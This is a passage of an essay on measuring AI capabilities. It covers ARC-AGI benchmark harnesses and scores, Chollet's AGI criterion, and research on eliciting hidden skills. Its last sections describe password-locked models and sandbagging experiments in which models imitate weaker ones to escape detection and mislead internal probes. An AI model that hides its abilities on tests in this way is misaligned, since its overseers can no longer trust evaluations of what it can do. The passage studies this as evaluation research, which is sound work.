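Using the same harness for every model can favour some models over others, much as a standard set of attacks can favour some defences. If each company adapts the harness to its own model, the company that spends most on tuning may get the highest score. ARC Prize has decided to publish both results with clear labels, which seems the best solution because they measure different things.

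Other harnesses are tuned too closely to particular tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 technical report describes one that researchers designed around a small set of public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on a different game. The model can play the first game with the right help, but its score on the second is a reason not to extend that claim to the rest of the benchmark.

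Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness. Some of the gain could come from selection, because the team gave any game that scored below 80 another run at a higher reasoning setting and counted the better score. If a model scored 60 or 100 on each game with equal probability, that rule alone would raise its average from 80 to 90. The games were also public, so the team could study them. Still, neither effect could plausibly explain a rise of 82 points. The model and the games were the same under both harnesses, so anyone who concluded from the official score that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't play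 these games was wrong.

### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI

In 2024 Chollet proposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion is attractive because it allows an adaptive test, in which testers may study the best systems and design any task that ordinary people find easy.

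"AI" could mean one system or all of them together, so the criterion has two readings:

- For every task that people find easy, there is an AI system that does it well.
- There is an AI system that does well on every task that people find easy.

A large enough collection of specialized programs could satisfy the first. Similarly, in the railway example, each test has a chatbot that passes it, but no chatbot passes all three. General intelligence presumably requires the second. ARC Prize's definition supports this, since it requires a system that can acquire "any" skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

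The second reading may be too demanding, however. A tester can rule out any one system with a task designed to defeat it, such as identifying a cat in a picture with a few altered pixels. If every system fails some task like this, no system will ever count as AGI by this standard, even if it can do nearly all human work. Testers could exclude tasks that defeat only one model, but then a system with a serious weakness that other systems don't share might count as general.

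The claim that nobody can create such a task is also a claim of inability, but about people rather than models. One such task refutes it, and a few failed attempts to create one barely support it. So a low score on a new ARC test can show that the criterion hasn't been met, while a perfect score only rules out that test as a counterexample.

Models have been beating the tests quickly. In March 2025, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. It announced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

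| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
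| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness | 70.3% |

The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2, and the 95.8% from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The competition scores aren't directly comparable with those of the big commercial models, because the entries have to run offline and cheaply. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 24% entry cost $0.20 per task. After that contest, ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-2 "remains undefeated", but a year later four teams had passed 85%.

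When models do badly on a new test, the result shows that those models, in that setup, had trouble with something people can do. It doesn't show that the trouble is permanent or that the next test will stay hard for as long. A low score at launch is partly a result of how the test was designed, as with Humanity's Last Exam, but design doesn't fully explain the low scores on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which ARC Prize analysed about five weeks after the launch, also scored below 1%.

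The human side of the comparison also involves selection. ARC Prize calibrated the games by testing them on people, and says that humans can solve all of them. But OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. The score penalizes wasted moves, so a 48% average doesn't mean that the average person failed half the games. Still, "easy for people" needs a definition, because a task that somebody can do well isn't necessarily one that most people can do well.

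The time it takes to beat each test may be better evidence than any one score. Competition entries took about 20 months to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9%, with an adapter, in just over five months. If designers have to work harder on each new test and it is still beaten sooner, that is some evidence that suitable tasks are running out, at least among short puzzles and games. ARC Prize stresses that its games are closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the result is impressive and says the key question is how robust the ability is.

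The next test may not bear on Chollet's criterion. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 should arrive in early 2027 and will require new ideas. Most people don't find it easy to come up with those. If the designers have to turn to tasks that are hard for people too, that would suggest that tasks easy for people but hard for models are becoming difficult to find.

### Succeeding if it tried

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores raise a philosophical question about what it means for a model to have an ability that it shows only under some conditions. In their 2024 paper *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed that a model is capable of doing something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying in this sense needn't involve intentions, and prompts and extra training can be ways of getting a model to try.

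This explains why testers use elicitation. A model that continues a maths problem with another maths problem, as if copying out a worksheet, has not tried to solve it, so its failure is little evidence about its mathematical ability. The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin also conclude that a comparison between models is fair only if the tester has got each of them to try. On this view, the standard ARC harness might be unfair to GPT-6.2 Astra, though one could reply that keeping good notes is part of the task.

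Philosophers have long objected to accounts of this form. In 1968 Keith Lehrer described a person with a pathological fear of red sweets. They would succeed in taking one from the bowl if they tried, but the fear makes it impossible for them to try, so it seems wrong to say that they can take one. A model might similarly have a skill that no ordinary prompt can activate. A passenger using a railway's chatbot can reasonably say that it can't do the task, but someone assessing danger can't, because a thief with a copy of the model could retrain it. Lehrer's objection therefore seems less damaging if the claim states who is asking and what they may do.

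A bigger difficulty is knowing whether a model tried. If success is the only sign of trying, every failure could be a failure to try, and no evidence could show that a model lacks an ability. Testers need an independent reason to think their methods would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

### Models trained to hide a skill

One way to get such a reason is to practise on a model whose hidden skill is already known. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 with "password-locked" models:

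1. Take a model with a known skill, such as solving maths problems.
2. Train it to use the skill when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.
3. Try to recover the skill without the password.
4. Compare the result with the model's score when it gets the password.

A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the skill completely. Training on one locked skill also tended to unlock others, even some with a different password. This unlocking of other skills is good evidence that the training revealed them rather than taught them, since demonstrations of one subject don't show how to do another.

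When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only mark the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked but was less dependable. It strengthens whatever earns a good mark, so it works only if the model occasionally gives a good answer. A locked model that does so once in 1,000 attempts provides something to reinforce, but one that does so once in a billion provides practically nothing.

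Later work made hidden skills harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues locked models by disrupting their internal processing. Prompting still recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training did. A tester who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't program.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a more adversarial experiment that involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A red team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. A blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers but couldn't do so reliably. Some imitated a weaker model too well to be detected from their answers, and methods that examined the models' internal activity were easy to mislead. Training on a single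 correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The researchers recommended that developers train a model on the type of task in the test before measuring its ability, which works even if nobody can tell which models are sandbagging.

Practice on models with deliberately hidden skills can make a failed search some evidence that a new model lacks the skill. Suppose a tester thinks a new model is equally likely to have a skill or lack it, and a method that recovers hidden skills 95% of the time finds nothing. The chance that the model has the skill then falls from 50% to about 5%. If the method works only half the time, the chance falls to 33%. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the new model would hide a skill in much the same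 way as the practice models. Researchers hid the skills in those models with a short period of training, and a skill hidden in some other way might be harder to recover.

In its 2024 guidelines, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, recommends that testers read the failed attempts and decide which failures are "spurious", meaning that a modest amount of extra work could fix them. Typical examples are refusing the task, misusing a tool and giving up early. Saving a correct program in the wrong folder, for example, doesn't show that a model can't program. If many of the failures are spurious, the score understates the model's ability and can't support a claim that the model is unable to do the task. METR also recommends a safety margin, because outsiders may find better prompts and tools after the test.

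The advice is hardest to follow, and matters most, when a model might be able to do something that no person can. Nobody could write the kind of demonstration that works so well on locked models. Testers would have to grade the model's own attempts instead, and for some tasks nobody would know how to grade them.
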